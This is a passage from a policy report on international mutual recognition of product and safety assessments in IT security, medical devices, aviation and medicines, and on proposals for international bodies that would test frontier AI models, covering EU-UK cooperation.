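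Slow certification was a worse problem. A Cisco executive said it commonly took 10 to 18 months, according to Nextgov's *GAO: Common Criteria is not common enough* (2006). Of the 18 federal agencies that answered GAO's questions about buying certified products, ten said the products on the American list were not the latest versions. An agency that followed the purchasing rules could therefore buy a product with faults that the manufacturer had already fixed in a newer version.

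The members originally recognised certificates up to the fourth of seven "evaluation assurance levels", which indicate how thoroughly a laboratory has examined a product. In 2014 they lowered the limit to level 2, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA* by BSI, Germany's cyber security agency. The main exception is for products evaluated against a "collaborative protection profile", a detailed set of requirements for one type of product that governments, manufacturers and laboratories write together.

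American officials had concluded that two laboratories could evaluate the same product and reach very different results, depending on what each chose to measure. Janine Pedersen, who ran the American scheme, said in Federal News Network's *NSA revamps processes to more quickly approve commercial technology* that the old evaluations had become more of a paperwork exercise than a test. According to the CCRA Management Committee's *CCRA Vision Statement* (2012), all members agreed that shared profiles would make results more repeatable and comparable, but two objected to the level 2 limit.

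atsec (2013), a testing company, complained a year later that none of the 119 profiles on the arrangement's website was a collaborative one. It blamed the arrangement's troubles on the members' failure to specify how competent laboratories and national bodies had to be, or how to supervise them. The American officials and atsec were probably both right. A detailed profile leaves laboratories less room to differ, but it does not show whether they do the work properly.

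The members eventually wrote the profiles, and by 2017 the one for network devices was in its second version. The American scheme also got faster after it dropped the levels, and it finished evaluating two Samsung phones before they went on sale.

Recognition is still uneven. The United States keeps products on its list for two years while other members keep them for five, according to *How Do Organizations Seek Cyber Assurance* (2022), and 45.9% of the people surveyed saw a lack of mutual recognition between the countries where they sold products. Britain stopped issuing certificates in 2019, citing limited demand and the declining relevance of product evaluations. It still recognises other members' certificates, so it relies on foreign evaluations but has no scheme of its own to compare them with.

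### One audit for five medical device regulators

Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States can all use the same audit of a manufacturer. An international forum of regulators launched the program as a pilot in January 2014, according to RAPS, a professional association for regulatory staff, and it became permanent in early 2017. Auditors examine how the manufacturer manages quality but do not decide whether a particular device is safe.

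The auditors check for compliance with ISO 13485, an international standard, and with each country's additional requirements in the same visit. Bouchra (2026) explains that regulators recognise the auditing organisations, supervise them and train the officials who assess them. The auditors fill in a standard report with the information all five regulators need.

Each regulator then decides how much to rely on the report. Canada has required manufacturers to hold a certificate from the programme since January 2019, according to Qualio's *Your complete guide to the Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP)*, but they must still apply separately for a licence for moderate- and high-risk devices. The United States does not accept the audit in place of its own pre-approval inspection for the riskiest devices. Brazil can use the report instead of an inspection if the manufacturer's previous inspection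 went well, and Japan uses it on a trial basis to exempt some manufacturers from site visits, according to Intertek SAI Global, an auditing company.

Mark Abdoo, an associate commissioner at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), said the programme had grown from 229 manufacturing sites in early 2017 to 6,459 by the third quarter of 2022. Canada probably caused much of this growth by requiring manufacturers to join if they wanted to keep selling there. The number of sites also does not measure how many inspections regulators avoided or how much money manufacturers saved.

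### The EU-US aviation agreement and the Boeing 737 MAX

The EU and the United States signed an agreement on aviation safety in 2008 (AIN, 2008), and it took effect on 1 May 2011 (Agence Europe, *Entry into force of EU/US safety standards agreement on 1 May*, 2011). According to EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, some approvals from one side are automatically valid on the other. For the rest, the importing authority reviews the approval in a "validation", but accepts many of the other authority's findings without repeating the work.

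The EU-US aviation safety agreement covers only the EU's own territory. Norway, Iceland, Switzerland and Liechtenstein belong to the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), but the agreement does not cover them, according to EASA's *EU - USA Bilateral Agreement*. Sharing a technical agency with the EU therefore did not give them the EU's recognition rights.

Aviation offers the clearest sign of savings in any of the four schemes, since EASA could charge less because it was doing less work. In December 2013 the two sides agreed to reduce EASA's fees for validating American designs (EASA, 2025, revision history). AJOT's *Aerospace pact lowers fees on U.S. companies and opens European access* describes a later decision on fees as the result of several years' work to reduce duplication.

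Doing fewer independent checks also had serious consequences. In 2017 EASA validated the Boeing 737 MAX, relying heavily on its approval by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA had delegated much of the detailed work to Boeing employees. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases new flight control software, acting on a faulty reading from a single sensor, had repeatedly pushed the nose down.

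EASA suspended flights on 12 March 2019, a day before the FAA did. It then ran its own test flights and its own review, which covered the rest of the flight controls as well as the faulty software. The FAA cleared the redesigned aircraft in November 2020. EASA cleared it on 27 January 2021 and set some conditions of its own, including a temporary ban on using the autopilot for certain high-precision landings.

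The agreement survived, and it let EASA withdraw its trust from one aircraft without abandoning the whole system. But EASA did this only after the crashes, and only because it still employed engineers who could review the design. Governments that rely on each other's AI tests could face a similar problem. A ministry that relied on METR's summary of Anthropic's model, for instance, would be indirectly trusting Anthropic, much as EASA had trusted Boeing.

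### The 1998 agreement between the EU and the United States

The *Agreement on Mutual Recognition* (1998) between the European Community and the United States has a general framework and six annexes covering telecommunications equipment, electromagnetic compatibility (whether devices interfere with each other), electrical safety, recreational craft, medicines and medical devices.

The US and EU made the most progress on telecommunications and electromagnetic compatibility. USTR's *1998 U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement Joint Committee Decisions* shows that they agreed on lists of approved assessment bodies for both. These subjects were relatively easy because the tests are largely physical measurements.

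Mutual recognition between the US and the EU went badly for medical devices. In December 2002, more than five years after negotiations had finished, the FDA, NIST and the European Commission were still reporting on a transition period. Electrical safety did no better. A thread on an engineers' mailing list, *MRA US-EU: Sectoral Annex Safety suspended*, discussed the suspension of that annex. The EU lets manufacturers declare their own electrical products safe and checks them once they are on sale, whereas American employers must use equipment that a recognised laboratory has already certified. The US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, later refused an EU request to adopt the European system, according to Safety and Health Magazine's *OSHA decides against using EU’s electrical safety system*.

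Mutual recognition took the longest to achieve for medicines, but it had the best outcome there. The EU-US annex on medicines was meant to let each side rely on the other's factory inspections, but the two sides never fully implemented the original version. They amended it in 2017, and it began operating on 1 November that year. By then the EU had assessed the FDA, but the FDA had to assess every national authority in the EU separately because each country applies EU law in its own way.

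The FDA's *U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement Frequently Asked Questions and Answers* (2023) describes how the agency assessed each EU country's inspection authority. FDA staff first observed an EU audit of the authority, including its inspection of a factory. The audit used 78 indicators from an international inspection scheme. The FDA then reviewed the authority's laws, conflict-of-interest rules, training records and sample reports. It began observing the audits in 2014 and recognised the last authority, Slovakia's, on 11 July 2019. Agence Europe's *Mutual Recognition Agreement on pharmaceutical inspections finalised* puts the whole process at five years for 28 countries.

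Before the amendment, the EU and the FDA sometimes inspected the same factory in the same year, even when it had a good record. Such duplication is now the exception, although neither side has said how much money this has saved. Since July 2019, European importers have also not had to repeat the testing of human medicines made and tested in the United States. EMA's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026) gives 29 May 2026 as the date the FDA's assessments for veterinary medicines ended, 28 years after the original agreement was signed. The agreement still does not cover human vaccines.

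### The same conditions applied to AI

Mutual recognition depends on the two sides having similar rules. The FDA describes American and European quality standards for medicines as "essentially harmonized", while the two sides' rules on electrical safety differed too much for recognition to work. Different rules also leave few assessors qualified for both markets. In machinery, Orgalim (2023), a European industry association, found that only 3 of about 160 EU notified bodies were also recognised American test laboratories.

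The Californian company faces binding duties in the EU, a voluntary framework in the United States and no general AI law in Britain. The three governments would struggle to recognise each other's certificates because they do not agree on what a model must do to pass. They could still copy the medical device programme, which combines a common core with national additions. For example, AISI and its partners could run one agreed test of the model's ability to break into computer systems, and Japan could add tasks in Japanese.

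Recognition also works better when products change slowly. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.1 on 1 September. A ten-month evaluation that began in June would have ended in April 2027, when at least one newer version was already on sale. According to an amendment to the EU rules for Common Criteria certificates, manufacturers can make minor changes without a new evaluation. A similar rule would help with AI only if someone could tell which changes were minor. A small amount of extra training might leave a model's intrusion skills unchanged but make it much easier to persuade the model to use them. Even aviation regulators can misjudge a modification, as they did with the 737 MAX, an update of an aircraft first certified in 1967.

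The medicines and medical device schemes partly avoid this problem by assessing the factory or the manufacturer, which changes more slowly than its products. The AI equivalent would be to recognise audits of how a developer tests and monitors its models. But OpenAI was changing its monitoring system while METR and Redwood were examining it. A well-run company can also still release a dangerous model.

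Checking assessors is essential but slow. At the FDA's pace of 28 countries in five years, one member of the Network would need about a year and a half to assess the other nine. An AI institute would also lack some of the FDA's advantages, including a ready-made list of indicators and an EU audit programme to observe. The Network's joint exercises have shown where institutes get different scores, but no member has formally assessed whether another is competent. Members could begin by sending staff to watch each other run a test, then agree on what a competent institute must be able to do.

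Mutual recognition is easier to accept when each side has a right to refuse it. The amended medicines annex in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Decision No 1/2017 of 1 March 2017 of the Joint Committee* (2017) lets either side reject a report in specific circumstances, such as when it contains serious inconsistencies. Either side may also suspend recognition of an authority or inspect a factory itself. It must give reasons for a rejection or suspension, and notice before an inspection. An AI agreement would need similar rules, because a newly discovered jailbreak can suddenly make a sound report misleading. Requiring reasons would also give the rejected side something to challenge, which Britain lacked in September 2026.

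Regulators also need legal power to share their evidence. The FDA could not readily send full inspection reports to European authorities until 2012, when Congress passed a law letting the agency share certain trade secrets without the company's consent. The FDA then had to get a written promise of confidentiality from each government and certify that the government could protect the information. AISI and the AI Office have no equivalent arrangement, and Article 78 of the AI Act might not allow one with a body that, like AISI, is not a regulator.

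Finally, mutual recognition works only if someone needs the assessment. Canada's requirement gave manufacturers a strong reason to join the medical device programme, and Britain stopped issuing Common Criteria certificates partly because few companies wanted them. Developers don't need a certificate to sell a frontier model in the EU, Britain or the United States, so recognising foreign certificates would currently save them nothing.

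### Recognising evidence instead of verdicts

Most of these difficulties are worst for a government that accepts a foreign verdict, such as "this model is safe to sell". Governments could instead recognise test data, or the competence of the laboratory that produced it, and draw their own conclusions. The history of the four schemes largely supports this more modest approach. Under the medicines annex, to accept a report "means to rely on the factual findings" in it, and the FDA and the EU can take different action against a factory after reading the same report. The five medical device regulators also use a single audit in different ways.

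Sharing evidence in this way would suit countries whose AI laws differ. If AISI gave Japan's institute a full record of its intrusion test, Japan could apply its own threshold for unacceptable risk, and Britain would not need one. The record would also remain useful as a baseline for comparison after a new model came out, whereas buyers would learn little about the new model from a certificate for the old one.

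Test results for AI models depend more on the testing method than factory inspection findings do. Two inspectors who look at the same broken filter will usually agree that it is broken, although the FDA accepts that inspectors who visit at different times may notice different things. AISI's score for a model, by contrast, depends heavily on how AISI set up the test. American officials found a similar weakness in the Common Criteria when laboratories chose what to measure. Japan would therefore need AISI's logs and settings as well as the score, and ideally enough access to repeat some of the tasks.

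Recognising competence has a different limitation because, as GAO noted of the American laboratories, accreditation does not guarantee their test data. Recognition usually lasts longer than any one model, which is an advantage in AI, but an institute's partners would have to review it as test methods changed.

Governments could start with one narrow test whose method is fairly settled, such as an automated benchmark run to an agreed protocol on an open model. Each institute would accept the others' logs as evidence, repeat a sample of the tasks, and could reject a result if it gave reasons. This would save only a little work, but before any government relied on shared results for a decision about a model's release, the institutes would learn how often they had to reject them.

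## Proposals for permanent international testing bodies

Institutes could accept one another's logs without a new body, but many governments want to go further. In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the president of the European Commission asked UN members to explore creating an international institution for frontier AI. It would set standards, make verification possible and bring states together when models reached certain levels of capability. Their statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), does not say who would pay for the institution or what it could do about a dangerous model.

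Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed the call. The United States and China are the two leading countries in frontier AI. The same week, Andy Burnham said he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming presidency of the G20, to which both countries belong.

Proposals for a permanent body fall into four groups: a Network with its own staff, a shared laboratory, an organisation that certifies national regulators, and an inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy.

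### A Network with its own staff

The smallest change would be to give the existing Network a secretariat and a budget. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, a paper from the American think tank IAPS, suggests three levels of membership. Countries with established institutes would be core members with full decision-making powers. Countries newer to the subject would be associates, with access to selected resources and a place in working groups. Companies, universities and other countries could join particular projects as observers.

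*Safer together*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, compares a secretariat that rotates among members with one that stays in a single country. Rotation stops one member from dominating, but priorities can shift and knowledge can get lost at each handover. A fixed office seems better for testing, because somebody has to look after the code, logs and translated tasks between exercises.

Such an office could start by running the public repository promised in the Paris Declaration, which has nobody to run it. In the text published by Government.nl, the signatories also recognised that the Network could make test methods and results more accessible to countries in different regions. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends that countries with AI institutes jointly develop the technical capacity for verification.

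A secretariat would have no more access to models than its members do. If AISI tested a Californian company's model under contract, the secretariat could see the results only if the contract allowed it. After a bad result, AISI would warn the company and perhaps the other members, and each government would decide what to do under its own law. The secretariat would probably need every member's agreement to publish, which would make it hard to release a finding that embarrassed one of them.

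*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of earlier proposals, recommends a much stronger arrangement, a treaty under which a network of institutes would oversee audits of the largest AI projects and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Most of the Network's members would have to give it the power to pause development, which their own institutes lack.

### A shared laboratory

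A few states could instead run one laboratory together. The usual model is CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, whose member states contribute according to national income and have one vote each.

Many proposals for a "CERN for AI" call for building AI as well as testing it. In one version described by Lawfare, certain kinds of advanced research would be legal only inside a secure international facility. Governments would then need a way to detect secret projects elsewhere. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes a partnership in which the United States, its allies and private companies would develop frontier models. The partnership would have full access to its models and could withhold any that failed a test, but it would be judging its own work, as AI companies do now.

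A laboratory that only tested models would be cheaper and easier to set up. Suppose Britain, Canada, Japan and Norway founded one. The Californian company could send its model to a single well-protected site instead of four, and Norway would gain access to experts it could not recruit alone. But the company could still refuse, unless a member state had a law that compelled it to cooperate. The four countries would also lose a second opinion if they closed their own test teams. After a bad result, the laboratory could only report to its members. The founders should let its director do so without a vote, so that no member could delay a warning.

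### Certifying regulators instead of companies

Robert Trager and co-authors proposed an International AI Organization in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), which *International Agreements on AI Safety* cites. The organization would certify countries, while national regulators would oversee companies and their models. Its auditors would check whether a country's rules met an agreed minimum and whether its regulator enforced them. Members could ban imports of goods that relied on AI from uncertified countries and stop exporting specialised chips to those countries.

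One model for these proposals is ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, which audits how well governments supervise their airlines. ICAO cannot ground an airline, but other governments can act on poor supervision. The United States makes similar assessments itself and bars a failing country's airlines from adding American routes.

If the United States lost its AI certificate, Japan might have to block the message sorter from Leeds as well as the Californian model, because the sorter contains the model. Japanese clinics would lose a useful product because of a failure by the US government. Members would therefore hesitate to use the penalty against a large country, although the threat might work against a small one.

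Later proposals keep the idea but change the incentive. Under Belfield's proposal, countries could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their regulation of frontier AI. The *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from the IDAIS meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, suggests that an international body could check how countries enforce their own safety rules, and that countries could make access to their markets conditional on compliance.

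Auditors who examine a regulator need access to its files and staff but not necessarily to the model, so developers would have fewer secrets to protect. Regulators also change more slowly than models. The FDA's assessments of European inspectorates show that this can work, though they took five years. The more immediate problem is that there are few AI regulators to certify apart from the EU AI Office.

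### An inspectorate

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the most common comparison for an AI inspectorate. Its founding statute, reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), took effect in July 1957. Member states fund the agency on an agreed scale, and its board takes most decisions by majority. If inspectors find a breach, the board tells the country to correct it and reports it to all members and the UN Security Council. The agency can withdraw its help, but only the Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member.

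AI inspectors would probably concentrate on data centres, chips and company records, because anyone with access to a model's weights can copy them, whereas the material that nuclear inspectors measure is difficult to produce. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes audit trails that are hard to falsify, hardware that can confirm what a developer has done, and legal protection for whistleblowers. Krawec's *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (2026) assesses 24 of the IAEA's tools for possible use on AI.

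These methods mostly check what a developer has done, so a separate test would be needed to show what its model can do. Checking developers' actions suits the strictest proposals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the size of training runs and restrict dangerous research, while letting people keep using today's AI. The worst thing its inspectors could find would be a forbidden training run, regardless of how the resulting model scored on tests.

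Independent inspectorates like the IAEA are uncommon in arms control. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* examined 99 verification mechanisms in 31 arms control agreements. In agreements between two countries, the parties checked each other in 58 of 61 cases. Even in agreements among several countries, a body created by the treaty did the checking in only 26% of cases. The paper recommends that governments start by overseeing AI laboratories directly and prepare an international inspectorate for the longer term.

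An international inspectorate would also find it difficult to recruit staff. Uppsala University (2026) estimates that nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer in frontier AI may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. The inspectorate could lose staff it had trained to the companies it inspected. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that AISI has attracted leading technical staff despite its lower salaries, so the pay gap does not make recruitment impossible.

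The table compares the four designs. Where a proposal does not specify a detail, the entry follows the organisation the design is modelled on or gives the most likely arrangement.

| | Network with staff | Testing laboratory | Certifier of regulators | Inspectorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Countries with institutes; others as associates | A few allies | Any country that accepts the standards | Most countries, including the US and China |
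| Funding | Members' contributions | Contributions by national income | Members' contributions | Contributions on an agreed scale |
| Source of authority | Agreement between governments | Founding treaty | Treaty, backed by trade and chip controls | Treaty |
| Access to models | Members' contracts with developers | Contract, or a member's national law | Usually none; auditors examine the regulator | Right to inspect data centres and records |
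| Decision rule | Consensus | One vote per member | Council vote on the auditors' report | Majority of the board |
| After a bad result | Each member acts separately | The laboratory warns its members, which can act | The national regulator must act, or the country may lose its certificate | The board demands a correction and can go to the Security Council |

### What the AI companies propose

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called for an international body several times. In February 2026 he told a summit in India that the world may need "something like an IAEA" (Outlook India, *AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026). In June, Altman and Pachocki wrote in *Built for broad benefit* (2026) that an international organisation should make coordinated action possible, including a slowdown of frontier development. In July, Altman proposed a "US-led international forum" that would analyse risks,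 set standards and supply technology to countries and companies that followed the rules (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

Altman cites the IAEA as a model for this forum, but the forum's main sanction would be the loss of access to technology. That could put pressure on Norway, which buys frontier models, but would have little effect on a seller such as OpenAI. Altman says the forum could also govern the AI laboratories, but that would require the United States to bind its own companies. A country that depended on American models might also hesitate to criticise the forum.

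Other company leaders' proposals start with national bodies. In June, Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that the government should have the power to keep dangerous models off the market after outside testing. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, prefers an industry-funded body that the government oversees, with voluntary reviews at first. The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* notes that all three men want the United States in charge. Either kind of American agency would at least give an international certifier a regulator to assess.

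AI companies' interest in international coordination comes largely from the debate about slowing AI development. A company that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to its rivals, so it wants proof that they have slowed down too. On 4 June, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated "pause" mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In late July, employees of several companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. Signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and his counterpart at Meta, Shengjia Zhao, as Fortune (2026) reported. The Institute for Progress counts more than 1,300 employees who supported the call.

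In September, Pachocki argued that voluntary safety commitments should become mandatory standards enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies (Mink, in *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*). Three days later, Lehane committed OpenAI to advocating compatible international standards on when development should slow or stop (*The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, 2026). Neither proposal includes a way for foreign inspectors to gain access to OpenAI's offices.

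*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that evaluators inside each company check whether it keeps its commitments, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that their governments then try to include authoritarian states. Anthropic has already let in METR, a non-profit, on these terms. A permanent body could employ such evaluators itself, so governments would not have to rely on a non-profit that the company had chosen.

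### Allies or everyone

A laboratory run by Britain, Canada and Australia could use intelligence channels that the three countries already share to report a method of attacking power grids. If China joined, each side would have to assume that the other's hackers might read the report, and members would probably share only summaries. But a group of allies would know little about how Chinese companies test and control their own models, and could examine a Chinese model only after its release, as the American centre did with GLM-5.2.

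Amodei would begin with democratic countries. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he supports cooperation with China on AI safety but wants the United States to keep its export controls. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) questions this approach. The approach's weakness is that a Chinese company has no reason to slow down because of an agreement it had no part in, and American companies know this.

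Altman's comparison with the IAEA is somewhat encouraging, since the agency operated while the United States and the Soviet Union were building up their arsenals. But an AI inspectorate would have to inspect the leading powers first, whereas the IAEA mainly checked countries without nuclear weapons, and neither superpower had to open its weapons programme to inspectors.

China has meanwhile created its own organisation. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The members include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil and Ethiopia. Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026) describes the agreement as a treaty, so WAICO has the legal form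 that the Network lacks.

WAICO's founding agreement aims to make AI beneficial, safe and fair, which is a much broader purpose than testing. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, presented it as an answer to the call of the Global South. He also promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Xinhua's reports on the founding do not mention joint tests or access to models. WAICO could add these later, but companies outside China would be wary of sending unreleased models to an organisation based in Shanghai.

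China could also cooperate on testing without WAICO. Chinese universities and laboratories formed the China AI Safety and Development Association in 2025 as a counterpart to the foreign institutes, though it does not belong to the Network. In September 2026, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The Institute for Progress wants the two governments to use their talks on AI to prepare verification measures as well. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by a group of Chinese and Western researchers, examines what such measures could and could not achieve. Pairs of countries have often inspected each other in arms control, so a direct arrangement between Washington and Beijing looks more likely than an early invitation to China to join a body of American allies.

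### Countries that use AI but do not build frontier models

Most countries would join a testing body as users of AI. In July 2026, all 193 UN member states had a seat at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that governments there prioritized building their own capacity and that the United States sent only working-level officials. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said at WAICO's launch that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI for everyone.

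These countries have practical reasons to want a say. Safeguards can work less well in languages with little training data, and a laboratory run by English-speaking allies might never test them in Telugu or Kiswahili. But Kenya's limited part in the Network's exercises shows that a seat on a board does not by itself lead to testing. A permanent body would help more by paying for computing and staff in Nairobi than by adding Kenya to another committee.

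Some governments support more than one international AI institution. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, praised WAICO, which his country helped to found, and two months later signed the call for a new international institution alongside Canada, Germany and the European Commission. A permanent body could make this easier by sharing its methods, training and non-sensitive results with every country and restricting dangerous details to members with secure systems. Other members would still have to take the conclusions of those with access on trust, but they might accept this more readily if some of their own experts worked in that group.

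### Whether a body could work without the United States

Most leading developers are American, and the US government showed twice in 2026 that it could cut off foreign access to their models. No international body could count on testing those models before release if Washington objected.

Altman proposes letting the United States lead, which would secure access to models but leave other members dependent on American decisions. The scientists at IDAIS instead suggest making market access conditional on testing. A large market such as the EU could require a test before a model is sold. But if an American order forbade the test, European customers would lose the model, and several European industries would lobby against the rule.

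Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI could act as an honest broker because it belongs to neither AI superpower, and they want it to invest in research on new subjects such as verification. That research can begin without American permission, as can tests of open models and models already on sale. A staffed Network or a small laboratory would therefore have enough to do without the United States, though its findings on the most capable models would often come late. An inspectorate meant to slow AI development would achieve little without US participation, because it could not inspect the leading companies.

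American policy can also change quickly, as it did after both interventions in 2026. If Washington became interested in an international body, one with trained staff and tested methods would be easier to join than one that existed only in a communiqué.

### Whether the science is ready

The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's plan for American regulation for specifying legal structures more fully than the measurements, thresholds and assessors they depend on. The criticism applies more strongly to an international body, because many governments would have to agree on each threshold. AI testing methods also become outdated quickly. Uppsala University notes that the inspection rules for chemical weapons have largely held since 1997, while AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months.

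One reply is to certify things that change less. Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett (2021), in *AI Certification*, recommend that certifiers emphasise lasting criteria for how a company governs its work, such as ethics training for developers, and update the technical criteria as AI changes. Certificates would then stay valid for longer but, like an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, would not show that a model was safe.

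Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can already constrain the development and release of frontier AI in ways that independent auditors can check. They are probably right about simple facts, such as whether a company tested a model before releasing it or fixed a fault it had promised to fix. An inspector can establish these facts without knowing how to measure the model's overall safety.

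Another reply is that governments must fund the science before it can mature. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford, finds that research now could make later agreements cheaper to verify and less of a threat to security. The IAEA also developed as it worked, and had existed for more than twelve years when the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 gave it most of its present inspection duties.

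Immature testing methods are therefore a good reason to postpone certifying models as safe, along with any automatic trade ban tied to certification, but a weaker reason to postpone hiring staff, running tests or calling meetings. The leaders who signed the September statement wanted an institution that could convene states when models crossed a threshold. If the threshold was wrong, governments would have held an unnecessary meeting, but the same mistake under Trager's scheme could shut a country's products out of foreign markets.

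## Cooperation between the EU and the UK

Britain and the EU could cooperate on AI testing without founding a new body, since both belong to the Network. In 2025 AISI and the AI Office helped run the same cybersecurity tests. On 20 November 2026 British and EU leaders said they intended to launch a digital partnership early in 2027, and that it could cover AI safety. The two sides have not announced a joint testing programme or talks on recognising each other's AI assessments.

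### From the first summit to the second

AI had little place in the first EU-UK summit, on 19 May 2025, when the leaders agreed on a new "strategic partnership". *EU-UK digital cooperation* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, notes that the joint statement did not explicitly mention digital policy. The leaders came closest with a new security and defence partnership, which covers cyber issues and the resilience of critical infrastructure. It is described in the Common Understanding, a work programme that the UK government published after the summit. Officials could have used the partnership to discuss AI models that can break into a power company's network, but it did not commit either side to testing such models.

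Six months later, the European Parliament's resolution *Implementation of the EU-UK Trade and Cooperation Agreement* (27 November 2025) called for "concrete and legally binding agreements" to back up the summit's promises. According to Niestadt, Parliament also asked Britain not to move too far from the principles of two EU laws on digital markets and online services. The resolution does not bind the Commission, whose digital partnerships with countries such as Japan have been political agreements without legal force. A partnership with Britain would probably take the same form, which would be enough for exchanging test methods but not for recognising certificates.

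In March 2026, Niestadt described digital cooperation as mainly dialogue, exchange of information and joint work in international forums. Britain and the EU had both signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI and contributed to the international AI safety reports. But they do not always sign the same texts. Britain refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. In September 2026, the president of the Commission signed the call for an international AI institution, but Britain did not join it.

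### What the leaders agreed in November 2026

The main results of the second summit were agreements to link the EU and British carbon markets, align British food rules with the EU's and let 100,000 young people from each side live and work on the other. *FAQ* (Edwicker, 2026), a summary from the campaign group Best for Britain, reports that the two sides also agreed to strengthen cooperation on AI and promote its safe and responsible development before Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027.

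EU and UK leaders have agreed to cooperate on AI in general and have said they intend to launch a digital partnership. Shepherd (2026) reports in *UK-EU ‘digital partnership’ proposals welcomed by industry stakeholders* that the partnership's structure and function are still unconfirmed. It could cover AI safety, digital wallets, quantum computing, trust services (such as electronic signatures) and secure connectivity. Joint tests, shared findings and mutual recognition are still only proposals.

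The Cabinet Office's *UK/EU Summit 2026* (2026) gives a similar impression, as it lists separate explainers on food, carbon markets and the youth scheme, but none on the digital partnership.

A committee of MPs had already complained about vague promises to the EU, and in June it asked the government to attach "clear policy workplans and milestones" to future agreements. The government replied, in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *UK-EU relations a decade on* (2026), that it would not rush negotiations or implementation. Caution makes sense for a food agreement that changes border controls, but it is a poor reason to leave a digital partnership without a first project, because AISI and the AI Office could run a small test without changing any law.

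### The proposals

The Tony Blair Institute's *Exploring EU-UK Collaboration on AI* (2024) suggested that the AI Office's Unit A.3 work with AISI on how to evaluate and monitor models, and that Unit A.2 develop risk assessments with a team in the British technology ministry. The institute also wanted shared computing, common standards and a place for Britain in the EU-US Trade and Technology Council, though it warned that a new American administration might weaken support for the council. A new administration has since taken office and has shown twice in 2026 how it can restrict access to models, so a direct arrangement between the UK and the EU now looks like the better option.

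*Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) set out a more detailed plan. For each of fifteen activities, it suggested which parts AISI and the AI Office should do jointly, coordinate, merely tell each other about, or keep separate. The two bodies would test released models jointly but keep separate any tests that need sensitive information or special access. The paper also suggested a common register of AI incidents and a "crosswalk" between British safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) and the safety and security reports that developers write for the EU.

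One of the plan's proposals is for the two bodies to recognise each other's evaluation results, but to interpret them separately when the methods are uncertain. The Network's exercises, which took place partly after the plan appeared, suggest that the methods for most frontier tests are still uncertain. The two bodies would therefore do better to exchange full records and interpret them separately for now.

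The industry group techUK called for closer cooperation in *Towards a UK–EU Partnership for a New Age* (2026), launched in Brussels on 10 September 2026. According to MLex's *Separate UK, EU tech sovereignty pushes risk fragmentation, lobby group says* (2026), the paper proposed mutual recognition agreements and an "AI assurance partnership" between AISI and the AI Office. The term "AI assurance partnership" could cover anything from regular meetings to a shared laboratory.

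*UK diplomats back closer EU AI ties, urge more European computing power* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that techUK wants recognition of "comparable regulatory requirements around AI". This would be closer to equivalence than to an ordinary mutual recognition agreement. It is the kind of recognition most valuable to techUK's members and hardest for the EU to grant. Senior British diplomats said the same day that their government was committed to deeper AI cooperation with the EU, but they spoke mainly about Europe's need for more computing power.

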